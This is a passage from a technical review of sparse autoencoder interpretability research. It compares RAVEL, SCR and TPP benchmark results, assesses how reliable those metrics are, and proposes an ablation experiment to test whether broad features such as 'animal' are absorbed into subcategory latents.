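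Huang and colleagues ran the wider test on Llama2-7B. On cities and other entities held out of training, an SAE with 16,384 latents scored 48.6, compared with 40.5 for copying the entire activation and 60.1 for an extended version of DAS. Even extended DAS couldn't separate country from language, though it could separate language from continent. Isolation of the country feature rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so a poor result at an early layer may be due more to the model than to the SAE.

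Results on Gemma-2-2B are better. In SAEBench, which uses a trained mask and averages results over cities and Nobel laureates, SAEs score around 0.7 and a supervised method scores 0.87. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) gives separate figures for one set of SAEs, 0.70 for cause and 0.74 for isolation, so both kinds of error are common. Matryoshka SAEs did best. Scores rose with L0, even above 400, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that an SAE with few active latents has to combine several concepts in each one.

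*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness beyond facts about cities. It used interchange interventions on tasks that included arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. SAE latents again did no better than neurons, and DAS did best.

### How reliable are these scores?

Chanin checked whether SAEBench's tests give stable results, whether their scores improve as an SAE trains, and whether those scores agree with the ground truth on synthetic data. SCR and TPP failed several of these checks.

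Five runs of TPP on the same SAE, with 50 ablated latents, gave a mean score of 0.094 and a standard deviation of 0.021. Two SAEs would have to differ by about 0.083, nearly as much as the mean score, for a single run of each to distinguish them reliably. With 500 ablated latents, both SCR and TPP scores fell during training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. With 10 ablated latents, SCR scores still fell for two of four SAEs.

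Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic benchmark with 16,384 known features. With 10 ablated latents, TPP had almost no correlation with how closely the decoder directions matched the true features (−0.03). For SCR, the correlation was 0.65 with 10 ablated latents but −0.64 with 500. A perfect SAE, built from the true features, got a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin advises against using either test.

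Concept-removal tests therefore give much less support to claims about hierarchy than they seemed to. If a better SAE can have a lower SCR score, a fall in SCR with width isn't good evidence that wide SAEs lose broad features. The higher SCR and TPP scores of Matryoshka SAEs are also weak evidence about hierarchy. Problems with the two tests may help explain why they disagreed about the best loss weights for Matryoshka SAEs. The first-letter results don't depend on either test. The audit is also limited, because its synthetic SCR tasks paired features from different trees and never paired a parent with its child.

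RAVEL performed better. Its disentangle score varied by only 0.2% between runs on the same SAE, and it was one of the few measures that could distinguish similar Matryoshka SAEs. The cause score alone was noisier, and the SAE that scored highest changed with the training seed. Chanin couldn't check RAVEL against true features because it requires intervening on a real language model.

A good RAVEL score, even a stable one, doesn't show that an SAE has one latent for "Europe" and another for "France". Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with the decoder directions or the encoder frozen at random values, or with the decoder directions allowed to move only slightly from a random start. These SAEs scored 0.73 on RAVEL, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. The mask can include any of 73,728 latents, which may be enough to form a useful combination from almost any set of directions.

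### Removing the broad latent from every subcategory

A more direct experiment would ablate the broad latent and measure the effect on each subcategory separately. To test an "animal" latent, researchers could give the model sentences about dogs, cats, horses and many other animals, each followed by a question whose answer depends on the category. They would set the latent to zero, leave the SAE's reconstruction error in place, and record how far the model's score for "animal" falls.

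Ablation alone can't test the subcategories on which the animal latent is already off, so researchers also need to remove the animal direction from the model's activation itself, using a linear probe to find it. A further ablation would take away only the animal part of the dog latent's contribution. The possible results for a dog sentence are:

| What is true of dogs | Zero the animal latent | Remove the animal direction | Remove the animal part of the dog latent |
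|---|---|---|---|
| The animal latent is complete | Score falls | Score falls | Little change |
| The dog latent has absorbed the animal direction | No change | Score falls | Score falls |
| The model doesn't use the animal direction | Little change | Little change | Little change |

If every subcategory gave the results in the second row, the broad feature would have split completely.

Dividing the fall from zeroing the latent by the fall from removing the direction gives a rough measure of coverage. If the falls are 1.8 and 2.0 for horses, the latent accounts for 90% of the effect. If they are 0 and 2.0 for dogs, it accounts for none, though the model depends on the direction equally in both cases. The ratio is meaningful only where removing the direction has a clear effect. Changing the activation by the same amount in random directions would show how much of the fall comes from the disturbance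 itself. Questions about how dogs differ from cats would test for hedging, because zeroing a clean animal latent shouldn't affect the answers.

The closest existing experiment switched first-letter latents off and on. Repeating the animal experiment at several widths, both with k fixed and with k rising, would show whether coverage of the silent subcategories returns in larger SAEs. The layer would have to be early enough for an ablation at the word "dog" to affect the model's output. Gemma-2-2B would be a better choice than Pythia-160m because its public SAEs already cover a wide range of widths.
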